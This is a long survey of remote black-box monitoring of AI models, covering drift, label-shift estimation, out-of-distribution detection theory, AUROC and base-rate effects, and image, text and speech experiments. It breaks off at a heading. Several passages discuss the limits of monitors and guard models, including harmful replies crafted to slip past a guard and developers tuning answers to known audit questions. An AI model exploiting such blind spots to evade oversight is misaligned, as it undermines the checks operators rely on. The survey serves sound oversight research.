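# Whether remote black-box monitoring of AI systems works across task types and data domains

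## What a remote black-box monitor sees and what it looks for

Remote black-box monitoring checks a working AI model from outside, using only its inputs and outputs. The monitor, usually a separate piece of software, has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or to its internal activity as it computes an answer. It is meant to warn when the model, its input data or its answers have gone wrong. Organisations need such monitors because many of them use models they do not own and whose internals they cannot inspect. Researchers have built many monitors, but it is far from obvious that one that works on photographs will also work on speech or chatbot text, or that one tuned to a particular hospital's scans will work on scans from a nearby hospital.

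Suppose a hospital has bought a program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The program labels each scan "bleeding" or "no bleeding". The hospital never saw the vendor's training data, and the right answer comes later from a radiologist, if at all. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, studied this situation at Stanford with a commercial detector that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. They trained five models to do the same job, and their monitor counts how many of the five agree with the commercial program. Of 2,919 scans, the program got 592 wrong. In 138 of those, all five models agreed with it, so the monitor gave no warning. Most of these 138 scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that closely resembles blood.

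Few hospitals have monitoring this elaborate. Interviewees for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* mostly described ad hoc checks, and one recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything. The evidence for the available tools is also thin. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, and 78 of these proposed a method or tool. Of those 78, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests under offline or controlled conditions, and only nine reported a test in live production.

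### Levels of access

How much a monitor can do depends first of all on what the service returns.

| What the service returns | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| A label only | "bleeding" | black-box |
| A label with a confidence score | "bleeding, 93%" | black-box, where the score is part of the ordinary answer |
| Text only | a chatbot's written reply | black-box |
| Text with token probabilities | the reply, plus the probability of each piece of it | grey-box |
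| Embeddings | a long list of numbers that stands for the input inside the model | grey-box |

A confidence score is the probability a classifier attaches to the label it returns. The classifier computes a probability for every class and picks the highest, so a service that returns only the label is withholding probabilities it has already computed. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses the strictest definition of black-box access, in which the monitor sees only labels, and acknowledges that the probabilities would make monitoring easier. Providers have a reason to withhold them, because outsiders can use them to copy the model.

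Language models raise the same issue. They produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before each token they compute a probability for every candidate. Some services return the probabilities of the few most likely candidates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues requested these probabilities through OpenRouter, a gateway to the models of more than 60 providers. They got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach (an endpoint is one address at which a provider serves one model). A monitor that depends on token probabilities would not have worked on the rest.

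The names in the right-hand column follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which defines grey-box access as any limited view of a system's inner workings and white-box access as full access, including the weights and the ability to retrain the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes token probabilities and embeddings as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term more broadly. It describes a hypothetical financial firm whose bought-in AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can examine the weights and the training data, while an outside regulator has only inputs and outputs. The firm has its logs, the assistant's standing instructions, the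 documents the assistant consulted and a record of the actions it took. The paper calls the firm's access grey-box, but the firm has no numbers from inside the model, so in the table's terms its view of the model itself is still black-box.

"Black-box" describes a monitor's access to the watched model and doesn't limit what the monitor itself may contain. Fang and colleagues, for example, can inspect every weight in their own five models. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran past chest X-rays from two trusts of the UK's National Health Service through two commercial X-ray readers. At one trust, they also passed the images to RAD-DINO, an image model from Microsoft, and used its embeddings to pick out unusual images without access to the internals of the commercial readers. So a monitor can use embeddings and remain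 black-box if the embeddings come from its own model, but it inherits that model's limits. Fang and colleagues' five networks learned from 18,370 head scans and can't help with chest X-rays or voice recordings.

### Watching traffic and sending test queries

A passive monitor reads the traffic that real users generate. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual setup, in which a logging component copies each request and response to separate programs that check them without slowing the service. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that passively observes one long run of a model and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs.

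An active monitor sends its own queries. Le Merrer and Trédan choose a set of inputs, store the original model's answers, and send the same inputs to the model again later.

The choice of inputs affects what an alarm can mean. If the share of "bleeding" answers rises in the hospital's ordinary traffic, more patients may be bleeding, or the vendor may have changed the program. Sending the same stored scans each week rules out the first explanation. However, each query requires a fee or some computing time, and the results give no information about the hospital's current patients.

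### Four monitoring jobs

The oldest job is to flag a single doubtful input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) separates two versions of this job, spotting inputs that a classifier gets wrong and spotting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on. It uses a low maximum softmax probability (the highest class probability a classifier outputs) as the warning sign for both. The two targets overlap only in part, because a program may read a strange scan correctly and miss a small bleed on an ordinary one. In the British trial, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of those had a real fault or peculiarity, such as a badly positioned patient or an implant. This is a good result for finding odd images, but it is not evidence about finding errors, because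 Luis and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the commercial readers got those images wrong.

The next job concerns a whole stream of inputs. As Klaise and colleagues put the difference, an outlier is an individual case, while drift is a matter of whether two batches of data come from the same source, which one settles with a statistical test. What the hospital really wants to know is whether accuracy has fallen. Measuring accuracy takes correct answers, though, and for medical images these are expensive, slow to arrive and sometimes in dispute among the experts. Monitors therefore rely on stand-ins. Luis and colleagues estimated from each patient's age and sex how likely a commercial reader was to report a given finding, then added up the evidence, scan by scan, that the odds had doubled or halved. They set each alarm threshold so that a stable reader would trip it about 5% of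 the time. One product set off alarms on three findings and the other on one, although neither vendor updated its model during the study. The trial involved many such tests with no correction for their number, and some of the alarms may be chance. (Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform.)

A monitor may instead look for model change, meaning any alteration of the model behind a service, such as retraining, compression or replacement. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) frames the task as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model's parameters are the same as when the monitor took its first measurements or that they differ. A good test keeps the sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed change low. In practice, a monitor can also pick up changes outside the parameters, since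 new standing instructions or a misconfigured server can alter the answers too. Server faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went undetected for weeks. A detected change may also be an improvement.

The remaining job is flagging harmful output, mainly in systems that generate text or take actions. Naveed and colleagues list toxicity and policy breaches among the things operators of these systems watch for. The common tool is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads a language model's inputs and outputs and flags harmful ones. The other jobs all compare behaviour with some record of what is normal, but a guard model needs a definition of harm instead, because a harmful answer may be entirely typical of the model that produced it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) describe a related problem, which they call a silent failure, in *Structural Baselines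 Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. In a silent failure, an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task) stops before the task is done, raises no error and ends with a fluent reply.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Klaise and colleagues define two kinds. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between an input x and its correct answer y, p(y|x), does not. For example, if the hospital buys a new scanner, the pictures may look different, but any given picture still calls for the same diagnosis. In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), does not. If the hospital starts sending the program scans from the emergency department as well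 as from out-patients, bleeds become more frequent but look the same as before. A further kind, often called concept drift, is a change in p(y|x) itself, as when radiologists revise what they count as a bleed worth reporting.

The kinds of shift are hard to tell apart in real data. The overall distribution of inputs is a weighted sum over the classes, p(x) = Σ p(x|y)p(y), so a label shift normally alters p(x) too. A monitor that looks only at the scans may then raise an alarm when only the proportion of sick patients has changed. The terminology is also inconsistent. Luis and colleagues classify a change in disease prevalence as covariate drift, and *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) lists eight common terms for distribution shift and several incompatible definitions of a "domain".

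### Scores, false alarms and base rates

Most monitors turn each case into a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score sets off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags. A lower threshold catches more problems and produces more false alarms, so researchers like to have a figure that does not depend on where the threshold lies. The usual one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of problems caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It has a simple reading:

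AUROC = P(score of a random problem case > score of a random normal case)

A perfect monitor scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. Below 50%, the monitor ranks normal cases as more suspicious than bad ones.

Neither figure gives the chance that an alarm is real. Take a monitor that catches 90% of problems with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and let 10,000 inputs pass through it. If 1% of them are problems, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 problems and 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs. Of its 585 alarms about 15% are real. If 20% of the inputs are problems, it flags 1,800 of them and 400 normal inputs, and about 82% of the alarms are real. The AUROC is the same in both cases, because it compares one problem with one normal case and takes no account of how many there are of each. In general, with a catch rate c, a false-alarm rate f and a share π of problems among the inputs, the share of alarms that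 are real is

cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π))

Published tests can mislead badly about the share of alarms that will be real in deployment. Naagarajan and Streif tried a text-only monitor on 165 runs of a customer-service agent. It caught 62.5% of the failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 98% of its alarms were real. But 144 of the 165 runs had failed, a rate they say no real deployment would match. At the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, about a quarter of the alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and about 6% if 1% did. The same problem affects tools that predict violent crime. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives rough figures for such a tool with an AUROC of 70%. About 70% of its flags are correct where half the people go on to offend, and about 10% where 3% do. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other.

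At Stanford, the effect appears between departments. Fang and colleagues calculated results for bleeding rates of 30%, 15% and 5%, close to the hospital's rates for emergency patients, in-patients and out-patients. When the program answered "no bleeding" at the emergency rate, acting on the monitor's warnings improved accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms, with false alarms at 1.1%. At the out-patient rate, that answer was already right 98% of the time, and the gain shrank to 0.41%, with false alarms at 1.4%. For the answer "bleeding", the gain instead rose from 4.7% at the emergency rate to 38% at the out-patient rate. The relevant base rate is the program's error rate. When bleeds are rare, more of the program's "bleeding" answers are wrong, so the monitor has more errors to find.

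### Three senses of "generalise"

A monitor can generalise to another task type, data domain or kind of failure, and generalising in one of these ways is weak evidence that it will generalise in the others.

A task type is a kind of job in a given medium, such as image classification, spoken-command recognition or sentiment analysis. A monitoring method can generalise across task types even when no finished monitor does. A rule like "raise an alarm when confidence is low" applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities, though the right threshold may differ. The Stanford method, which trains several models for the same job and counts their votes, might also suit many tasks, but someone would have to collect data and train new models for each one.

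A data domain is the source and subject of the data within a task type. Natural photographs and tissue slides are different domains, as are scans from two different hospitals. Even a small change of domain can affect how well a monitor works. In Naagarajan and Streif's main experiment, an agent served simulated customers of an airline and of a shop. On the airline tasks, failing runs tended to be longer, and a monitor that measured only transcript length reached an AUROC of 74%. On the shop tasks, the same monitor reached 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

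Failures can differ in kind even when the task and data stay the same. Naagarajan and Streif also sorted the failures behind their text-only result by what the agent had done. The monitor's AUROC was 94% for failures where the agent had made a wrong change to the customer's records, and 75% for those where it had given up or handed the customer to a human. Both comparisons rest on the same 21 successful runs, so the gap is uncertain, but a test set made up mostly of wrong changes would have given this monitor a higher score than one where the agent had mostly given up or handed the customer over.

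## What theory says outputs alone can reveal

The mathematics of black-box monitoring treats a classifier as a rule that turns an input x into a label, so it is the same whether x is an image, a recording or a passage of text. But the assumptions behind a given result may hold only for some task types and data domains.

### Estimating class shares from predicted labels

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) begins with the example of a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. In August, about 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and the detector flags about that many. In January it flags 5%, and the clinic wants to know how many patients really have pneumonia, but nobody has labelled the new X-rays yet. The paper's method, black-box shift estimation, estimates this from the predicted labels, provided that only label shift has occurred,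 meaning that pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

The method needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier outputs each label for each true class. The clinic can build one from old cases with confirmed diagnoses. Write p for the old period, q for the current one, y for the true class and ŷ for the classifier's output. The output of a fixed classifier depends only on the input. If the inputs within each class look as they did before, the classifier must therefore treat each class as it did before:

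q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

Adding up over the true classes gives the share of each output in current use:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The monitor can count the left-hand side, and the confusion matrix supplies p(ŷ|y). That leaves one unknown class share q(y) for each class and one equation for each label, which the monitor solves by inverting the matrix. With two classes, A and B, let a be the rate at which the classifier outputs A for true As, b the rate at which it outputs A for true Bs, and r the share of As among the current outputs. Then

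current share of A = (r − b) / (a − b)

Besides label shift, the method requires that every class now in use also occurred in the old data, and that the confusion matrix has an inverse. With two classes, it has one whenever a and b differ. The classifier can be quite inaccurate, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. If 34% of 1,000 outputs are A, chance alone gives r a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The estimate's standard error is this figure divided by a − b, which is about 2 points if a is 90% and b is 20%, but 15 points if a is 60% and b is 50%. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound on the squared error that grows with 1/σ², where σ (the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix) measures how far the matrix is from having no inverse. The bound shrinks as the clinic gathers more labelled old cases and more unlabelled new ones. For a perfect classifier,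 σ equals the share of the rarest class, so rare diseases are hard to track even then.

Label shift is a plausible assumption where the class produces the input. A disease causes the shadow on the X-ray, and an epidemic does not change what the shadow looks like. Spoken commands are similar because a speaker chooses a word and then says it, so "stop" sounds the same even if users start saying it more often. The assumption fails when the hospital buys a new scanner or the users buy new microphones. It is often doubtful for text. The share of negative reviews may rise because customers dislike a new product, and they will complain about it in words that the old reviews never contained.

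Generated text has no fixed list of labels, so a monitor must first sort replies into categories, for instance with a guard model. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful replies, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and currently flags 6.7% of all replies. The formula then puts the true share of harmful replies at 2%. This estimate is right only as long as harmful replies resemble the ones on which the operator measured the guard model, and people trying to evade the guard model have an incentive to make them look different.

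### Identical outputs, different accuracies

The formula returns a number even if its assumption is false. Suppose A and B are equally common at first, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of As and 80% of Bs. Its accuracy is 85%, and it outputs A 55% of the time (half of 90% plus half of 20%). If it later outputs A only 34% of the time in use, at least three explanations fit the drop.

| What has changed | True share of A | Right on A | Right on B | Accuracy |
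|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: A has become rarer | 20% | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Covariate shift: inputs that draw the output A have become rarer, and each output is as reliable as before | 35% | 79% | 90% | 86% |
| The classifier has got worse on A, and the class shares are the same | 50% | 48% | 80% | 64% |

Under label shift, A's share is (34% − 20%) / (90% − 20%), or 20%, and accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%. If the shares have not changed, Bs mislabelled as A still account for 10 points of the 34%, and correctly labelled As account for the other 24. The classifier is then right on only 48% of As, and its overall accuracy is 64%. The outputs are the same in both cases, so an operator who assumed label shift would report a three-point fall in accuracy when the real fall might be 21 points.

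Errors can also cancel out. If the classifier became right on only 80% of As and 70% of Bs, with the classes still equally common, it would again output A 55% of the time. Accuracy would have dropped from 85% to 75%, but the monitor's count would not have changed.

Watching the inputs as well does not solve the problem. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even perfect knowledge of the old labeled data and the distribution of the new inputs does not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. Determining it requires assumptions about the shift that leave only one possible relation p(y|x) between inputs and correct answers. If two relations fit, they differ on the right answer for some inputs, and some classifier will score better under one than under the other. So no method can estimate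 accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

Their illustration has the same structure as the label-shift and covariate-shift rows of the table. Two classes produce overlapping inputs, and the mixture of inputs changes in a way that either label shift or covariate shift could have caused. Every classifier's error rate differs between the two cases, so no method can estimate it correctly in both. Garg and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method, average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from the share of confidence scores above a threshold.

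Later work has extended the result without finding a way around it. Some classifiers return a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability for each class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without labels from the new data, a method that meets this requirement in every case consistent with the data must sometimes include labels that don't belong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that research on label-free estimates has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from, although a change in the population and a fault in the data can occur together.

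Researchers in different fields choose different assumptions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the class shares in the training data as its reference, whereas label shift assumes that those shares change. Most of its estimates of a radar detector's error rate were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. In a clinic during an epidemic, the same approach would probably count a real rise in pneumonia as detector error.

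The best reply to the impossibility theorem is that operators rarely have to work without any assumptions or labels. If the hospital has radiologists check 100 randomly chosen cases, the measured accuracy will usually fall within 8 points of the true accuracy when that is 82%, and within about 9 points when it is 64%. That is normally enough to tell label shift from a serious decline on class A, but not 82% from 86%. Sometimes labels are the only possible evidence. In one example in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), random noise corrupts the labels while the inputs stay the same. The classifier's outputs don't change either, so a monitor without labels has nothing to detect. But the classifier's reliability is now the same for every input, so a modest labelled sample is enough to estimate it.

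Operators can test the label-shift assumption too. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old inputs to match the estimated new class shares, then comparing them with the new inputs. A mismatch larger than sampling error is evidence against label shift. A match is weaker evidence for it, because in the example from Garg and colleagues the inputs would match perfectly even under covariate shift. To distinguish the two in that case, the operator needs outside knowledge, such as whether there is an epidemic or the radiology department has changed its equipment.

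### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

Theorists have separately studied whether a detector can learn to flag single unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider a detector that trains only on normal data and is then tested on a mixture of normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They call OOD detection learnable for a given set of possible situations if some training method approaches the best achievable error in every situation in the set as the training data grow. If the set contains every possible situation, no training method achieves this, except in trivial cases.

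One obstacle is overlap, where the same inputs can occur as normal and as OOD. Suppose that 30% of normal inputs and 60% of OOD inputs fall in one region and are thoroughly mixed there. If 10% of all traffic is OOD, the region contains 27% of the traffic as normal inputs and 6% as OOD inputs, so the detector makes fewer errors by accepting everything in it. If half the traffic is OOD, the figures are 15% and 30%, and the detector should flag everything in it. The training data contain no OOD inputs and therefore no information about which situation the detector will face. Fang, Li and colleagues express the requirement as a linear condition. For every share α of OOD inputs,

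lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal inputs + α × lowest error on OOD inputs

In other words, a single rule must be able to do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once.

Even without the overlap, OOD detection can fail, because OOD inputs may lie in the gaps that any finite training set leaves between its examples. Fang, Li and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently large fully connected neural networks and for detectors that threshold their maximum softmax probability (MSP), OOD detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has 1,889 digits, so we can conclude little from the theorem about any training set that someone could collect.

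Detection is more likely to be learnable when a minimum distance separates normal from OOD inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends most of the results to AUROC and discusses standard image tests in terms of this separation. Telling handwritten digits from photographs is an easy case that a suitable detector can learn. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with different object classes, are much more alike. Their inputs may overlap, in which case detection may be unlearnable by either measure. The 2022 and 2024 papers both conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

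Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are less pessimistic, although they prove one stronger negative result. They refute a conjecture by Fang, Li and colleagues by showing that a lack of overlap between normal and OOD inputs may be insufficient even for a detector that can use any rule and any number of examples. They then drop the requirement that one sample size, fixed in advance, be enough for every situation. A detector that keeps collecting examples until it has enough can learn the task if a known minimum distance separates normal from OOD inputs, or if the two don't overlap and at least one follows a sufficiently smooth distribution.

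Garov and Chaudhuri's basic procedure accepts an input only if every situation consistent with the training examples would make it in-distribution. If the minimum distance between in-distribution and OOD inputs is known, the procedure accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects examples. They think it is plausible that practical methods do well because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties of this sort.

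An operator would have to check for those properties in each domain. A chest X-ray sent by mistake to the hospital's head-scan program is probably far from every normal input, but a head scan from a slightly different machine may not be. Pixel distance also has no meaning for text, where monitors usually compare embeddings. The distance between normal and OOD texts then depends on the embedding model, which can place two quite different texts close together if it doesn't capture what distinguishes them.

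### Doubt about the label and doubt about the input

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common OOD detectors measure the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If a picture of an aeroplane shares some of the dog features, the classifier may label it "dog" with high confidence. A high MSP means only that the classifier gives one of its labels a much higher probability than the other, so the picture may show neither a cat nor a dog.

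Confidence-based scores can both flag ordinary images as OOD and miss images that are OOD. Many ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a large training set for image classifiers, show several objects, so a classifier rightly assigns low confidence to any single label. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to distinguish such photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 60%. They also tested 14 image models with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, and MSP and similar scores missed more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

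The problem was worse in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on data like its training data. At the same false-alarm rate, the scores missed over 95% of inputs from a different dataset, SNLI, and over 92% from another, QNLI. The SNLI figure is less worrying because SNLI has the same task and the same three answers. The model may well have judged many of those inputs correctly, and failing to flag the ones it got right did no harm.

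A black-box monitor can also measure how far an input lies from the training examples, but it must take the embeddings for this from a model of its own. This signal has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 54%. In larger models, keeping only the embedding directions that best separated normal from out-of-distribution (OOD) images raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions differed between OOD datasets. Those that helped with one set of unfamiliar objects made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A detector tuned to one kind of OOD image may therefore do worse on another, even within image classification.

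The remedies Li and colleagues tried brought partial gains. They added a third class for "anything else" to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Training a classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most tests with new classes, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures. Detection improved slowly as models grew. Even the largest, trained on internet-scale data, left an error of more than 5% that no method based on its embeddings could remove.

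Still, these scores measure doubt about the label, which is often what an operator cares about, because such doubt is a natural warning sign of a misread scan, whether or not the scan is unusual. Li and colleagues object to using ensembles (several models for the same job, as in the Stanford monitor) as OOD detectors, because the models' uncertainty about the right rule shrinks as training data accumulate, while strange inputs remain possible. The Stanford team, however, used disagreement between models to find misread scans rather than OOD inputs.

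An operator who needs to find foreign inputs can use the "anything else" class if its examples resemble the inputs that will turn up. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars, which constantly encounter unfamiliar inputs. A hospital department gets a narrower range of foreign inputs, such as images of the wrong body part or a badly positioned patient, and it can test a detector on examples from its own archive.

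### The choice of queries

Active monitors and auditors also have the difficulty of deciding what to ask. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers must rely on their own ideas about which ones matter, and these ideas bias the results. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper also considers an auditor who suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. From outside, the auditor can only compare some answers. It would be stronger evidence of even-handedness if the auditor could examine the model's internal activity and found no trace of the user's politics there.

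The paper is right that, in general, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions, but a modest assumption can be enough for a useful guarantee. If an operator draws 3,000 queries at random from real traffic, can recognise a failure, and finds none, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that traffic is below 0.1%, whatever is inside the model. The operator has to keep the queries secret from the developer and repeat the test when the traffic changes. A passive monitor does not have to invent queries.

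Random sampling is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If one query in 100,000 triggers a failure, 3,000 random queries will miss it 97% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that even choosing each query based on earlier answers cannot remove the uncertainty when unsafe behaviour depends on a hidden context that tests rarely trigger.

An outside test also doesn't show why a system failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a tester who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard still doesn't know which component failed or how to repair it. This matters more to the developer than to a hospital, which can stop using a program without knowing why it failed.

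Choosing queries in a biased way helps with some tasks. For example, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for changes in language models with border inputs, on which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely, so a small change in the model can change the answer. Because these inputs are far from a representative sample of what users ask, they can reveal that a model has changed, but not how many users now get worse answers.

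## Experiments on flagging single inputs in images, text and speech

When a classifier returns class probabilities, the simplest warning sign is low confidence. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this signal on images, text and speech, using the small neural networks of the time. Researchers still compare newer methods against it. Li and colleagues think that detectors of this kind are designed to answer the wrong question, but they grant that low confidence remains a highly competitive signal.

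### Maximum softmax probability

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the MSP is 67%. Raising the first logit to 4 lifts the MSP to 94%, because softmax uses the exponential function, which grows fast. Hendrycks and Gimpel see this growth as a reason networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its MSP averaged 91%.

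An MSP of 91% doesn't mean the answer has a 91% chance of being right. The monitor relies only on how MSP ranks the inputs. To test MSP as a detector of errors, Hendrycks and Gimpel split a classifier's test answers into right and wrong ones and used AUROC to measure how well MSP separated the two groups. To test it as a detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, they compared ordinary test inputs with inputs from another source.

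The threshold for an alarm doesn't carry over from one task to another. The MSP can't fall below 50% with two classes, but it can fall to 1% with 100. In the 2016 experiments, the average MSP on unfamiliar inputs ranged from 47% for news stories on subjects missing from the training data to 93% for words from weblogs.

### The first test across three media

MSP detected errors with an AUROC of between 82% and 97%. On images, the AUROC fell as the classifiers' error rates rose. It was 97% for handwritten digits (1.7% of images wrong), 93% for the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 (5% wrong) and 87% for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 (21% wrong). On text, the AUROC differed between two programs with similar error rates. It was 89% for one that labelled the parts of speech in tweets (12.6% wrong) and 82% for one that judged film reviews (11.9% wrong). Hendrycks and Gimpel gave no such figure for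 speech, because a transcript is seldom simply right or wrong. Their evidence that low confidence reveals errors is therefore limited to images and text, though their tests with OOD inputs also cover speech.

| Task | Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average MSP on the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | CIFAR-10 photographs | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
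| Reading digits | handwritten digits | characters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| Judging sentiment | film reviews | product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Naming the topic | 15 internet newsgroups | five other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Labelling parts of speech | newswire | tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Labelling parts of speech | newswire | weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| Recognising speech sounds | English speech | the same speech with background noise | 98–100% | 52–60% |
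| Recognising speech sounds | English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

Low confidence worked better than guessing in every test, so the signal generalised across media to that extent. But the medium was a poor predictor of the signal's strength. The AUROC ranged from 61% to 95% for text and from 85% to 99% for images. Even within topic classification, it was 92% and 95% on two collections of news stories but 75% on the newsgroups.

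The weak result on weblogs may be harmless. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that weblogs are unusually close in style to newswire, and high confidence is appropriate if a program labels their words correctly. Printed letters are more worrying because a classifier that can only answer with a digit is wrong about every one of them, yet its average MSP was still 92%. Confidence also didn't consistently fall as inputs became stranger. The digit classifier's MSP separated digits from other handwritten characters with an AUROC of 96%, but from one kind of random noise with an AUROC of only 90%.

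### Two speech recognisers

The figures of 98% to 100% for noisy speech are the highest in the table, but a remote user might not be able to reproduce them. At each moment of the recording, the recogniser gives a probability to every speech sound and to a "blank" symbol, which stands for no new sound. Networks trained this way output the blank with high confidence most of the time, whether or not the recording is noisy, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the blank's logit before applying the softmax.

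Suppose that at one moment of a clean recording the blank has a probability of 99% and the sound "s" has 0.8%. If the blank is removed and the other probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, "s" has 80%. If noise then cuts the original probability of "s" to 0.4% and raises that of "f" to 0.3%, the MSP stays at 99% with the blank but falls from 80% to 40% without it. A remote user can do the same calculation by dividing each of the other probabilities by one minus the blank's, but only if the service returns the probabilities for every moment and to enough decimal places. If it returns a transcript with a single confidence score, the user can't remove the blank.

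Hendrycks and Gimpel then built a second recogniser, which takes 11 consecutive slices of sound and classifies the speech sound in the middle one. They again mixed full-volume speech with background noise at 30% volume. The AUROC ranged from 68% for restaurant noise to 94% for a babble of voices.

Noise more than doubled the errors in the first recogniser's transcripts but raised the second's error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%, so the second's outputs showed little sign of trouble. Output signals therefore reflect how much an input disrupts the model, not how new the input is. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the recognisers also differed in design. Hendrycks and Gimpel give only an average error rate for the distorted speech, so it is unclear whether babble, the easiest noise to detect, also caused the most errors.

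The explanation is, however, consistent with a general argument from Li and colleagues. Engineers design networks so that harmless changes to an input don't change the prediction. An image classifier, for example, should give the same answer when the object moves to the left. The better this works, the less an operator can learn about such changes from the prediction. This doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to catch errors, but one who wants early warning of a failing microphone would get none until the transcripts started to get worse.

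Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an extra network on the second recogniser's internal layers, using artificial hiss and rumble as examples of abnormal sound. It detected the realistic background noises, which were not in its training data, with an AUROC of 95% to 100%. A black-box monitor can't read those layers, but its operator could train a detector on the recordings it receives.

### TRUST-LAPSE

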